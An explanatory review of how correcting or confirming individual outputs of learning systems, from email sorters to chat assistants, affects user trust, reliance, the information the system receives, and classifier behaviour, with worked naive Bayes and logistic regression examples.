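# How correcting or confirming a model's individual outputs changes the model and the user's trust

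## Feedback on single outputs and the measurement of trust

Instance-level feedback is a person's response to one output of a learning system, a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. For example, a program that sorts an office inbox by topic might label a message "baseball", and the user either confirms the label or changes it to "hockey". That response may change the sorter, if its developers use it in training, and may also change how much the user is willing to rely on the sorter later.

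Evidence conflicts on how giving feedback affects a user's trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people who corrected a face detector trusted it less. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, found that the chance to give feedback raised trust in a weak email sorter. Such results are hard to compare without first defining the terms, because "feedback" covers several acts and researchers have measured "trust" in several ways.

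### Kinds of feedback

The inbox example comes from Smith-Renner and colleagues, who asked online workers to imagine that they had to sort their boss's email and were trying out a model that might help. Some participants gave instance-level feedback by telling the model whether each message was about hockey or baseball. Others gave feature-level feedback, which concerns what a system should base its predictions on, by naming the three words they thought most useful for classifying the message and the topic those words indicated. Naming "goalie" as a hockey word provides part of the reason for the label, and that reason is relevant to every other message containing the word. When a participant only changes one message's label to "hockey", the reason has to be inferred during training.

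Feedback on an output can be a verdict, which only marks the output as right or wrong, or a correction, which replaces a wrong output with the right one.

An override changes one output for the user's own use and leaves the model as it was, but to the user it can look exactly like a correction. For example, a user may drag a message from the baseball folder to the hockey folder. The message stays there, but the program doesn't record the change for training and will file a similar message under baseball the next day.

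Outcome feedback, as Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) use the term in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, shows a person what happened after a prediction so that they can see how accurate they and the system were. For example, a weather app's user gets outcome feedback when they see whether it rained as forecast. This feedback may change the person's opinion of the model, but it doesn't change the model itself.

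Instance-level and feature-level feedback are both used in interactive machine learning, in which a user trains a model by repeatedly reviewing its outputs, responding to them, and seeing how the updated model behaves. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, credit the idea to Fails and Olsen, whose 2003 tool Crayons let people correct an image classifier by drawing on the pictures it had got wrong. Each update changes the model only slightly and the user checks the result, whereas in classical machine learning a specialist picks the whole training set beforehand and each training run changes the model a great deal. Dudley and Kristensson warn that people label inconsistently, which makes the model worse, and that this can affect trust because users who do not notice their own mistakes blame the system.

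Many of these systems also display a local explanation, which describes why the model gave one output. A global explanation describes which inputs matter across all of a model's predictions. In the email study, the local explanation highlighted the three words whose probability differed most between baseball and hockey messages. A user who sees these words can object to the reasons for a label as well as to the label itself.

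### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this research uses the definition of trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could come to harm. By this definition, users need to trust a message sorter that deletes messages before they read them, but hardly need to trust one whose labels they can all check at a glance.

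Reliance is what a person does with an output, such as following or ignoring it. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. They use a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust therefore does not always lead to reliance. A plant operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

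People can also rely on a system more than they trust it. An assistant with ten minutes to sort 300 messages might rate their trust in the sorter at 2 out of 7, having seen it confuse the two sports all week, but accept nearly every label because there is no time to read the messages. Anyone who looked only at the assistant's behaviour would infer high trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the general point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of studies of AI-assisted decisions, that a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

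Perceived accuracy, a person's estimate of how often the system is right, is one of the beliefs in this scheme. It influences trust but is not the same as trust, since a user might think a mail sorter is right 90% of the time and still refuse to trust it with mail from the company's lawyers.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is some paper mill operators, who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. A fall in trust is therefore sometimes an improvement, as when correcting a mediocre email sorter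 makes a user's inflated opinion of it more accurate. An experiment that reports only that trust fell does not show whether it became better calibrated.

### How researchers measure them

The most common measure of trust is a questionnaire. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to rate their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with "The system performs reliably" and two other statements, one comparing the outputs with those of a highly competent person and one on how easy it was to follow what the system did. They analysed the three answers together. This is common practice, but the statements cover different things. If someone finds a bad system very easy to follow, the combined score does not show their low opinion of its reliability. Smith-Renner and colleagues used a single statement about the task itself,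 which began "I would trust this model to correctly categorize my boss's emails", and asked separately about acceptance, or willingness to use the model.

The best-known longer questionnaire is a 12-statement scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, with items such as "The system is deceptive". Expert reviewers for HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) note that the developers never reported how they turned a list of words into the finished statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements as questionnaire items. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, McGrath and colleagues later tested the scale on present-day AI applications and shortened it to three items. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether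 people intended to rely on the system. The review cautions that a high or low score does not prove good judgment, which depends on whether trust responds to evidence about performance and whether the person's actions suit the risk of the task.

Researchers measure perceived accuracy by asking for a percentage. In the 2026 experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues had people estimate after each round of outputs how often the system had been right in that round, and told participants in the face-detection experiment not to count. The researchers had set the true figure at 80%, so an estimate of 70% was ten points too low. This makes a percentage easier to check than a score out of seven, since no one can say what score an 80% accurate system deserves. The same team also treats the estimate as an indirect measure of trust, because trust changed with people's estimates in earlier work by Yin and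 colleagues.

However, such estimates can be slow to change. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI system's help. After every decision, they learned whether the system had been right, then reported on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the new report was identical to the one before. Some people may have kept the same belief, while others may have changed it too little to bother moving the slider, or rounded to a familiar number. The data cannot distinguish these possibilities, so unchanged estimates are weak evidence that experience had no effect.

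Reliance calls for a record of behaviour. One simple measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the person's answer matches the system's. It runs into trouble at once, because two parties who both know the answer will agree without either relying on the other. Asking for the person's own answer before the system's output appears gets around this. The switch fraction then counts how often people change their first answer after seeing the output, and where the answers are numbers, a finer measure is available, the weight of advice. Ahn and colleagues define it as

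weight of advice = (initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI prediction)

Suppose someone first puts the chance of an event at 40%, sees an AI prediction of 80%, and settles on 60%. The weight of advice is (40 − 60) / (40 − 80), or 0.5, because the person moved halfway to the AI's prediction. Staying at 40% gives 0, and adopting the 80% gives 1. The value can also fall outside that range. Moving to 90% gives 1.25, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting, and moving back to 30% gives −0.25, which they call contradicting. The ratio becomes unstable when the two initial predictions are close together, because the denominator is small, so the team discarded cases in which they were less than 15 percentage points apart.

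The formula does not account for the quality of the advice. Ahn and colleagues chose it for that reason, to keep what people do separate from how well the model performs. A weight of 1 may therefore be sensible or disastrous. To tell which, a researcher has to check whether the advice was correct and count over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Raees and Papangelis recommend distinguishing these and other measures from reliance itself.

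### What learning the outcome does to reliance

In two online experiments, Ahn and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made each prediction first alone and then with the prediction of a model that was right about 79% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned them to six conditions: no explanation, a global explanation or a local explanation, each with or without outcome feedback after each couple. Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while neither kind of explanation had a robust effect.

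That average includes some odd behaviour. Among people who learned the outcomes, overshooting rose from about 8% of cases to 21%, and contradicting rose from about 3% to nearly 7%. When following the model had just made someone's prediction worse, they tended to give its advice less weight on the next couple of predictions, even though the model was better than they were overall. Final predictions improved only modestly in the first experiment and not reliably in the second, so people gained less than their increased reliance on the better-performing model would suggest.

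In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the third experiment, the chatbot argued in the fifth conversation against a correct answer that the student was confident in. Among students who were told the right answer after each earlier conversation, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded 67%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Among students who were not told the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

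Outcome feedback raised reliance on a fairly good model in one study and lowered it on a useless one in the other. Users' initial reliance also matters. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more if it performed well, but reliance was mostly high from the first conversation and fell when the evidence went against the assistant.

Their earlier experiments also show real people behaving like the hurried assistant with the inbox. In the first, all the students learned the right answers. Those whose chatbot had been wrong in all four opening conversations later rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had switched to its answer on the last question. They felt unsure about that question, so some would have switched anyway (the researchers put the average chance rate at about 40%), but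 the excess is still considerable. In the second experiment, students didn't learn the right answers. They judged that the always-wrong chatbot made false statements more often than the always-right one, but they followed the two about equally often, 89% and 90% of the time.

These results complicate any experiment on correcting a system. A person who changes "baseball" to "hockey" has usually read the message and knows its topic, so they notice the sorter's error as they correct it. If their trust then drops, the cause may be either the work of correcting or seeing the error. Separating the two requires a comparison group that sees the same errors but corrects nothing. For this reason, Honeycutt and colleagues asked every participant in their 2020 face-detection experiment to judge whether each output was right, but asked only some of them to correct the errors.

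## The forms of feedback and what each tells the system

Marking an output as wrong and correcting it require different amounts of effort and give the system different amounts to learn from. Both fall in the middle of a range of feedback, from continuing without comment to explaining the mistake in words.

### From silence to a written remark

The least a person can do is carry on using the system. The log then shows only behaviour: the user copied a reply, skipped it, or asked something else. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, take copying as their example and write the record as a product:

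Y = Y* × T

A logged copy means the user liked the reply and was ready to act on that opinion. If the log shows no copy, the user may have liked the reply but done nothing, not copied it because they disliked it, or disliked it but wouldn't have copied it even if they had liked it. A developer who counts every uncopied reply as a failure mislabels the satisfied users who did nothing. The number of mislabeled users depends on the kind of reply, because people often copy a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

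Silence can also count as agreement when users are free to object, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. ReGroup, a tool for building contact groups on a social network, instead treats skipping a suggested name as a sign that the person doesn't belong in the group. Dudley and Kristensson warn against relying on such inferences, since a user who leaves an item out of a category may not mean it as a counterexample.

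A thumbs up or down records approval or disapproval of one reply. The product may store more than the click. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, analyses thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude that include the conversation leading up to the rated reply. The click still doesn't show what the user reacted to. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study of how 32 products collect feedback, raises this weakness of binary votes.

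Marking an output right or wrong takes one click, like a thumbs up or down, but covers only whether the output is correct. A user might give a thumbs down to a true answer because it is too long, whereas marking an inbox label "wrong" means that the label is false.

A rating shows how good or bad an output is. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10, which separates a poor output from a terrible one, but a 3 out of 10 doesn't give the system a better output. A choice between two outputs does identify a better one, though the user may have disliked both. The same paper attributes the popularity of such comparisons to an assumption that people find them easier than giving scores.

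When a user changes a message's label from "baseball" to "hockey", the system can store the message with the corrected label as a new training example. If a user redraws the box that a face detector put around a face, or rewrites one sentence of a drafted letter, the system can also compare the two versions to find what changed. The comparison doesn't reveal why the user made the change, since someone may rewrite a sentence because it was false or because it sounded rude. The user may also have found the unchanged parts only tolerable.

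A remark in conversation can contain any of these, along with the reason, but the system has to interpret it first. Metz and colleagues describe a simple method in which a second program classifies the remark's sentiment as −1, 0 or +1. The score is easy to use in training, but scoring "No, the meeting is on Tuesday" as −1 discards the correct day.

### The information in a verdict and in a correction

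Information theory gives a way to compare how much information a verdict and a correction each provide. Learning that an outcome with probability p occurred provides log2(1/p) bits, so learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit.

Suppose a message has one of ten equally likely labels, and the system guesses one. If the user supplies the right label, the system gains log2(10) = 3.32 bits of information, because that label had a probability of 1/10. If the user only says "wrong", the system gains log2(10/9) = 0.15 bits, because the guess had a 9/10 probability of being wrong. Nine candidates remain, and identifying the right one would take another 3.17 bits. The correct label therefore provides about 22 times as much information as "wrong" alone.

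"Right" carries the full 3.32 bits, because it identifies the label. But a guess among ten equally likely labels is right only one time in ten, so a verdict carries 0.47 bits on average. The gap between a correction and "wrong" widens as the number of labels grows:

| Equally likely labels | Bits in a correction | Bits in "wrong" | Candidates left after "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
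| 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 999 |

When there are only two possible labels, rejecting one also identifies the correct one. For example, if an inbox contains only baseball and hockey messages, a user who rejects the label "baseball" has indicated that the message is about hockey.

A trained system usually guesses better than chance. Suppose the sorter is right 80% of the time and the other nine labels share the remaining 20% equally. "Wrong" is now the less likely answer, so it carries 2.32 bits, while "right" carries only 0.32. "Wrong" still leaves nine equally likely labels, so naming the true one would add 3.17 bits, as before.

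A yes-or-no verdict tells the system less than a full label, but it partly makes up for this by being quicker to give. In *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020) had three people check a model's guesses on 100 images from a collection with 1,000 categories. Each check took 2.72 seconds on average, compared with about a minute to find the right category from scratch. For a set of images with 100 categories, the team then compared using 10,000 full labels with using 3,000 full labels and 47,000 yes-or-no answers. They counted each yes-or-no answer as one bit, which made the two budgets nearly equal.

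The yes-or-no answers produced a model that was 4 percentage points more accurate, but only when training also used the "no" answers, by pushing the score of each rejected category to zero. A model trained on the confirmed guesses alone did worse than the one trained on full labels. Most of the confirmed images were easy ones that the model could already classify.

*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013) compares a learner that receives only "right" or "wrong" after each guess with one that receives the true label. In theory, if one of the available rules fits every example, the learner with only right-or-wrong feedback has an error rate at most roughly k times as high, where k is the number of labels. For an inbox with ten labels, that could mean up to about ten times as many mistakes.

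### Who chooses the output

In active learning, the model chooses which examples a person labels. It usually picks the ones it is least certain about, as Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. If an inbox sorter gives one message a 51% chance of being about hockey and another a 99% chance, it would have the user label the first, because that label is harder to predict and so provides more information. Dudley and Kristensson describe a similar speech transcription tool that shows users the uncertain parts of a transcript. Changing the acceptable error rate changes how many of these parts users see.

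In many other systems, users respond to whatever they notice. Dudley and Kristensson's examples include a program that labels animal behaviour in video. A biologist watches the footage, corrects wrong labels they notice, and can then retrain the program. EluciDebug, an email sorter that Teso and colleagues discuss, also lets users choose which messages to give feedback on, and they can correct the importance of individual words.

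Each approach misses some errors. A sorter that asks only about uncertain cases won't ask about a message it has confidently put in the wrong folder, but the user may find that message while looking for something else. Users can't correct a mistake they never see, and they have little reason to confirm the hundreds of labels that are right. Metz and colleagues therefore recommend taking account of whether the system or the user chose the output for feedback. Developers know how the system draws its sample, but they have to estimate what leads users to respond.

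### Optional and mandatory feedback

People rarely use optional feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Small samples can still be accurate if they are representative, but people who click often differ from people who don't. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies, of which 800 satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users click, the developer receives 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Only 29% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the replies satisfied the user. The developer can't detect this error from the clicks alone, because an assistant that satisfied only 29% of its users would produce the same counts if everyone were equally likely to click.

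Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with a public collection of chatbot replies, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for true quality. Across the bias strengths they tested, the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but it required knowing in advance roughly how often thumbs up arrive and how far thumbs down outnumber them. Without that knowledge, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points. They also cite a real deployment where 34% of ratings were positive, while their own earlier work on the method estimated the true quality at 83%.

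Unhappy users don't always give most of the ratings. In the Claude data in *Who's in Charge?*, 75.7% of ratings were thumbs up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. According to the paper, users chose whether to rate, so the figures don't show how many of Claude's users were satisfied.

Mandatory feedback removes this kind of selection by asking for a response to every output, or to a random sample. The closest comparison of optional and mandatory feedback comes from an analysis of Yahoo! Music song ratings in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024). When people chose which songs to rate, they gave one star most often and five stars next most often. When they had to rate ten songs drawn at random, one star was again the most common, but each higher rating was rarer than the one below it, and very few songs got five stars. Part of the difference probably comes from what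 people choose to listen to, since a random song is less likely to be a favourite. But opinions also affect the decision to rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) reports a survey of Yahoo! Music users in which 64.85% said that their preferences influenced whether they rated a song, and most said they rated songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about.

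Mandatory feedback interrupts people and makes those without an opinion give one anyway. Participants in Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 face-detection experiment had to judge every output. A user who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button once a month has a very different experience, so effects on trust in such experiments may not carry over to optional buttons.

### Feedback in chat logs

People also give feedback in what they type next, without pressing a button. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such remarks into five categories. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. The examples below are illustrations.

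| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Summarise it in five lines", typed again in other words | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure? Which year was that?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I meant the 2024 report" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thanks, great job" | 9 |

Only 18 of the 101 remarks included a correction, but some of the others are more useful than a bare "wrong". A request for clarification suggests that the reply was on the right track but incomplete. When a user rephrases a request, a developer can compare the old reply with the new one, assuming the new one is better. Praise may be rare because it brings the user little benefit, whereas pointing out a mistake can get them a better answer.

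Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied the same categories to every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback made up more than half of the messages later in a conversation. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and a closer reading showed that users often praised a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing.

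Even a clear correction may apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If a developer trained the model on that correction, other people who asked for pasta might get vegan recipes they didn't want. The team used a language model to decide which criticisms from real conversations should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it accepted 47.9% of them. A human reviewer checked a sample of its decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

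### Predicting likes and dislikes

If a model could predict from a conversation whether the user was satisfied, developers would depend less on the few people who click to rate answers. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *UXBench*, a set of tests built from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. In a sample of 40,000 sessions, they found only 65 explicit dislikes, but 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. They also counted 756 "skims", where the user replied too soon to have read the answer properly.

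In the prediction test, 26 language models read 2,000 exchanges, half with positive and half with negative feedback from the user, and judged whether each user was satisfied. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 75.3%, identifying 89.1% of the satisfied users but only 61.5% of the dissatisfied ones. All 26 models were better at identifying satisfied users than dissatisfied ones. The gap was widest for DeepSeek V3, which identified 99.7% of the satisfied users and 11.6% of the dissatisfied ones. The models all date from June 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

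The reasons for the dislikes help explain why the models missed so many of them. The team classified 34.3% of the negative cases as mainly about wordy or repetitive replies, 24.8% as mainly about incomplete work, and only 11% as mainly about factual errors. A model that checks only whether a reply is true will therefore overlook most of these complaints. A developer who treats every thumbs down as a sign that the answer was wrong will also often penalise a model for a true answer.

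Asking five of the models to infer the user's knowledge, goal and mood before predicting whether the user was satisfied raised accuracy by 4.54 percentage points on average. The team also trained its own model on about 17,000 exchanges with explicit feedback. It reached 77.2% accuracy and recognised 72.4% of the dissatisfied users, more than any of the 26 models.

Three people with years of experience in customer service each judged 50 exchanges and did no better overall, scoring between 66% and 74%. Some of the clicks may have been careless, and others may have depended on things the text didn't show, such as what the user already knew or how rushed they were.

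## How a correction changes a classifier

An override fixes one output, but a correction can also improve later ones. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of programs that people train by marking up images, treats fixing the current output and improving later ones as separate results. In one study it covers, five people outlined organoids (tiny lab-grown tissues) with two programs, working at the same speed with each. The program that scored lower on the images they were working on (0.72 against 0.76) scored higher on test images (0.51 against 0.42).

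To improve later outputs, the developer can either retrain the model with the corrected example included, or update it online, which means adjusting it slightly as soon as the correction arrives.

### Retraining and online updates

Suppose a user changes a message's label from "baseball" to "hockey". To retrain the classifier, the developer adds the message with its new label to the training set and fits the model again to the whole set. The correction counts as one example among the others. Grassi (2026) points out in *OCRR*, a test of how well classifiers learn from corrections, that the next retraining may also be hours or days away.

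An online update uses only the new example. In logistic regression, a common type of classifier, the sorter has a weight for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the total into a probability p that the message is about baseball. One online step is

w ← w + η(y − p)x

Here w is the list of weights, and x has a 1 for each word that occurs in the message and a 0 for each word that doesn't. The user's label y is 1 for baseball and 0 for hockey. The developer chooses the learning rate η, a small number that sets the size of the step. Words that don't occur in the message keep their old weights, because their x is 0.

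Suppose the sorter gives a message a 95% probability of being about baseball. If the user confirms the label, y − p is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If the user changes it to hockey, y − p is 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, so the weights move 19 times as far, in the opposite direction. The confirmation has little effect because the output was already close to the user's answer. Neural network classifiers usually have the same term in their final layer's update, so confirming a label that already has a high probability has little effect on them too.

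Even a correction, the larger step, may not change the label. If the message has ten different words and the learning rate is 0.1, a confirmation raises the probability of baseball from 95% to 95.2%, and a correction lowers it to 88%. It would take four corrections to change the label from baseball. A higher learning rate would change it sooner but also make the user's mistakes more damaging.

### A worked example with one word

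The effect of retraining is easiest to see in naive Bayes, a classifier that works by counting words. Suppose it has been trained on eight baseball emails and eight hockey emails, and the word "season" appears in five of the baseball emails and one of the hockey emails.

Developers usually apply add-one smoothing, which adds to each class one imaginary email with the word and one without it. Without smoothing, a word missing from one class would get a probability of zero there. The estimated share of baseball emails that contain "season" is then (5 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.6, and the share of hockey emails is (1 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.2. Since the classes are the same size, this word alone gives odds for baseball of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.0, or a probability of 75%.

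Now the sorter labels a new message containing "season" as baseball, and the user changes the label to hockey. After retraining, two of nine hockey emails contain the word, so the hockey share rises to (2 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 3/11. The sorter also takes account of how common each class is, and that ratio is now 8 to 9. The new odds for baseball are

0.6 / (3/11) × 8/9 = 1.96

or a probability of 66%. The sorter would repeat its mistake on the next message of this kind. The table shows what happens as the user corrects more such messages, and compares this sorter with one trained on 100 emails per class, where "season" appears in 60 baseball emails and 20 hockey emails.

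| Corrected hockey emails containing "season" | Odds for baseball, 8 emails per class at the start | Odds for baseball, 100 emails per class at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 2.54 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 2.44 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

The label changes when the odds fall below 1. The odds are roughly the number of baseball emails containing the word divided by the number of hockey emails containing it, so the label changes once the hockey count catches up. That takes four corrections in the small sorter, which starts with 5 baseball emails and 1 hockey email containing the word, and 40 in the large one, which starts with 60 and 20.

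The better trained a model is, the less a single correction changes its output. The first correction lowers the probability of baseball by about nine percentage points in the small sorter and by less than one in the large sorter. A confirmation has even less effect, raising the large sorter's probability from 74.4% to 74.7%. Dudley and Kristensson compare training a model interactively to moving an object with high inertia, which may barely respond to a single push.

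This inertia can be useful. If the large sorter's training emails resemble the inbox, about three quarters of messages containing "season" are about baseball, so a sorter that switched to hockey after one exception would make more mistakes overall. But a user who has just corrected a message sees only the same error again.

### When one correction makes a large difference

A single correction can still change a well-trained model a lot if it fills a gap in the training data. Suppose none of the large sorter's 200 emails contains "goalie", so the word favors neither hockey nor baseball. After the user corrects one hockey email that contains it, the word alone makes hockey twice as likely as baseball.

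In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) found a similar pattern in a program that looks for defects in photos of factory products. The program stores small patches of photos of normal products and flags a new photo if any part of it differs too much from them. If an inspector says that a flagged product is normal, the program adds patches from that photo to its store, which takes effect without retraining. Because the only labels are "normal" and "defect", an inspector who rejects one label also supplies the correct one.

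The team simulated the inspector using the true labels and measured the effect on photos that were not used for corrections. Their score is the probability that the program rates a random defective product as more abnormal than a random normal one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

When the program started with ten photos, corrections significantly improved the score for 12 of the 15 kinds of product and material, and significantly worsened it for none. For metal nuts, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.93 after an average of 42 reviews. When the program started with a full training set, usually of more than 200 photos, adding every patch from each corrected photo improved the score for four kinds, hardly changed it for five whose scores were already nearly perfect, and left it flat or lowered it for the other six.

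The four that improved were the ones whose stored patches covered normal products poorly. For toothbrushes, a single round of correction produced 0.139 of the total improvement of 0.146, and most rounds produced none. For the six that didn't improve, most of the new patches duplicated ones already in the store. When the program added only patches unlike those it already had, the losses disappeared for five of the six.

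### Early corrective systems

Early tools let users correct a classifier quickly and soon see the effect. In Crayons, an image tool from 2003, a designer who wants to track hands paints some pixels as skin and some as background. The program classifies the remaining pixels, and the designer paints over its mistakes. Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, argue that retraining must take no more than one to three seconds for this process to work. They rejected neural networks as too slow to train and chose decision trees, which classify each pixel through a series of simple tests. Painting also produces many training examples quickly, typically around 100,000, so users can change how the model classifies with a few strokes.

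An algorithm that trains more slowly can get the user to a good model sooner if it generalises better. Sporring reports a comparison in which ten Crayons users trained a skin classifier with two algorithms. They reached the target accuracy in under four minutes on average with the slower algorithm, which generalised better, and in more than ten minutes with the faster one.

In *Corrective Feedback and Persistent Learning for Information Extraction*, Culotta, Kristjansson and colleagues (2006) wrote that a system needs to be able to both collect corrections and learn from them after release. They wrote that if it repeats an error the user has corrected, "the user will be justifiably disappointed". Their program copied contact details from web pages and emails into the fields of an address book. It worked out the labels of neighbouring words together, so correcting one field could also fix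 others. For example, if it read "Charles" as the first name in "Charles Stanley" and the user changed the first name to "Stanley", the program changed the surname to "Charles".

In simulations, a user needed 6.31 actions per record on average to fill in everything by hand. Correcting the program's errors one by one took 0.73 actions, or 0.63 when the program recalculated each record after its first correction, which could fix other fields. The model itself stayed the same until the corrected records went into its training set.

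The team also found that correcting a random wrong field saved slightly more work than correcting the wrong field with the lowest confidence. A little new evidence can change a low-confidence label, so correcting a field next to it may be enough. Similarly, in an inbox, one correction may change the label of a message that the sorter rates 52% likely to be about baseball, but it does not change the label of a message rated at 95%.

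### How corrections can make a model worse

Some corrections are wrong because people misread messages or misunderstand the labels. A few people may also relabel items incorrectly on purpose to protest against automation, as Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) warn in *SURF*. As the model improves, these mistakes make up a larger share of corrections. Suppose a user checks a model's labels on 1,000 messages and misjudges 2% of them. If the model is right about 950, the user will correct 49 of its 50 errors but also change 19 right answers to wrong ones, so 28% of the corrections will be wrong. If the model is right about 990, the user will make about 10 good corrections and 20 bad ones. When a user wrongly changes an answer the model was confident about, an online update registers a large error and takes a large step in the wrong direction.

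One bad label among thousands has little effect, but a new model has few other labels to dilute it. Abbas and colleagues calculate that wrongly marking one defective product as normal could add up to 784 bad patches to the defect detector. That is a few percent of the patches in a detector near its limit of 12,000, but ten times the 78 in a detector that started with ten photos. A mistake would therefore do the most damage when the detector has started with few photos, which is also when corrections helped most.

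Even accurate corrections can make a model less accurate, because they don't represent all the inputs it will receive. In the naive Bayes example, after 40 corrections, "season" appears in 60 of the large sorter's 140 hockey emails, or 43%, although the true share in the inbox may still be 20%. The word is still more common in the baseball emails, at 60%, but hockey emails now outnumber baseball emails by 140 to 100. The sorter therefore leans very slightly towards hockey when a message contains "season", even if three quarters of such messages are about baseball, and has become worse at sorting them. Confirmations help to prevent this by adding ordinary messages to the training set, though each one changes the model little.

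The damage can be hard to notice. Corrections made the defect detector worse on new photos of some kinds of product, but even for those products, its results on the photos under review improved. The detector had stored patches from the corrected photos, so it recognised those photos when tested on them again. A developer therefore has to measure progress on items that nobody has corrected.

A correction also changes how the model classifies similar inputs. The model can't generalize without this, but the change can go too far. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first version of a hand tracker missed much of the skin. After the designer painted in the missing parts, the next version found most of the hand but also mistook some of the background for skin, so the designer had to paint again. *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples* (2025) describes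 a small add-on that corrects a finished model's errors and requires fewer resources than retraining. The add-on was less effective than full retraining, and it sometimes distorted predictions for emotions that resembled the corrected one. Such changes may affect outputs that users had learned to trust.

Abbas and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they tried to correct missed defects. The program misses a defect that looks like one of its stored normal patches, so they had it delete the patches closest to the defect. In one test on toothbrushes, this lowered the score from 0.81 to about 0.55, close to guessing. The program had also used those patches to recognize normal toothbrushes, which now looked abnormal too.

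A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Teso and colleagues point out that a label gives the user no direct control over which inputs the model uses. They cite image classifiers relying on watermarks that happen to appear with the right answer in the training data. A colleague who writes about baseball may end every email with "Sent from my tablet". Each time the user confirms the label "baseball", an online update raises the weights of both "tablet" and "pitcher", and retraining adds one to each word's baseball count. Each confirmation strengthens the link between "tablet" and baseball, so the sorter may eventually file the colleague's email about hockey under baseball. To remove that link directly, the user would have to correct the model's reasons as well as its answers.

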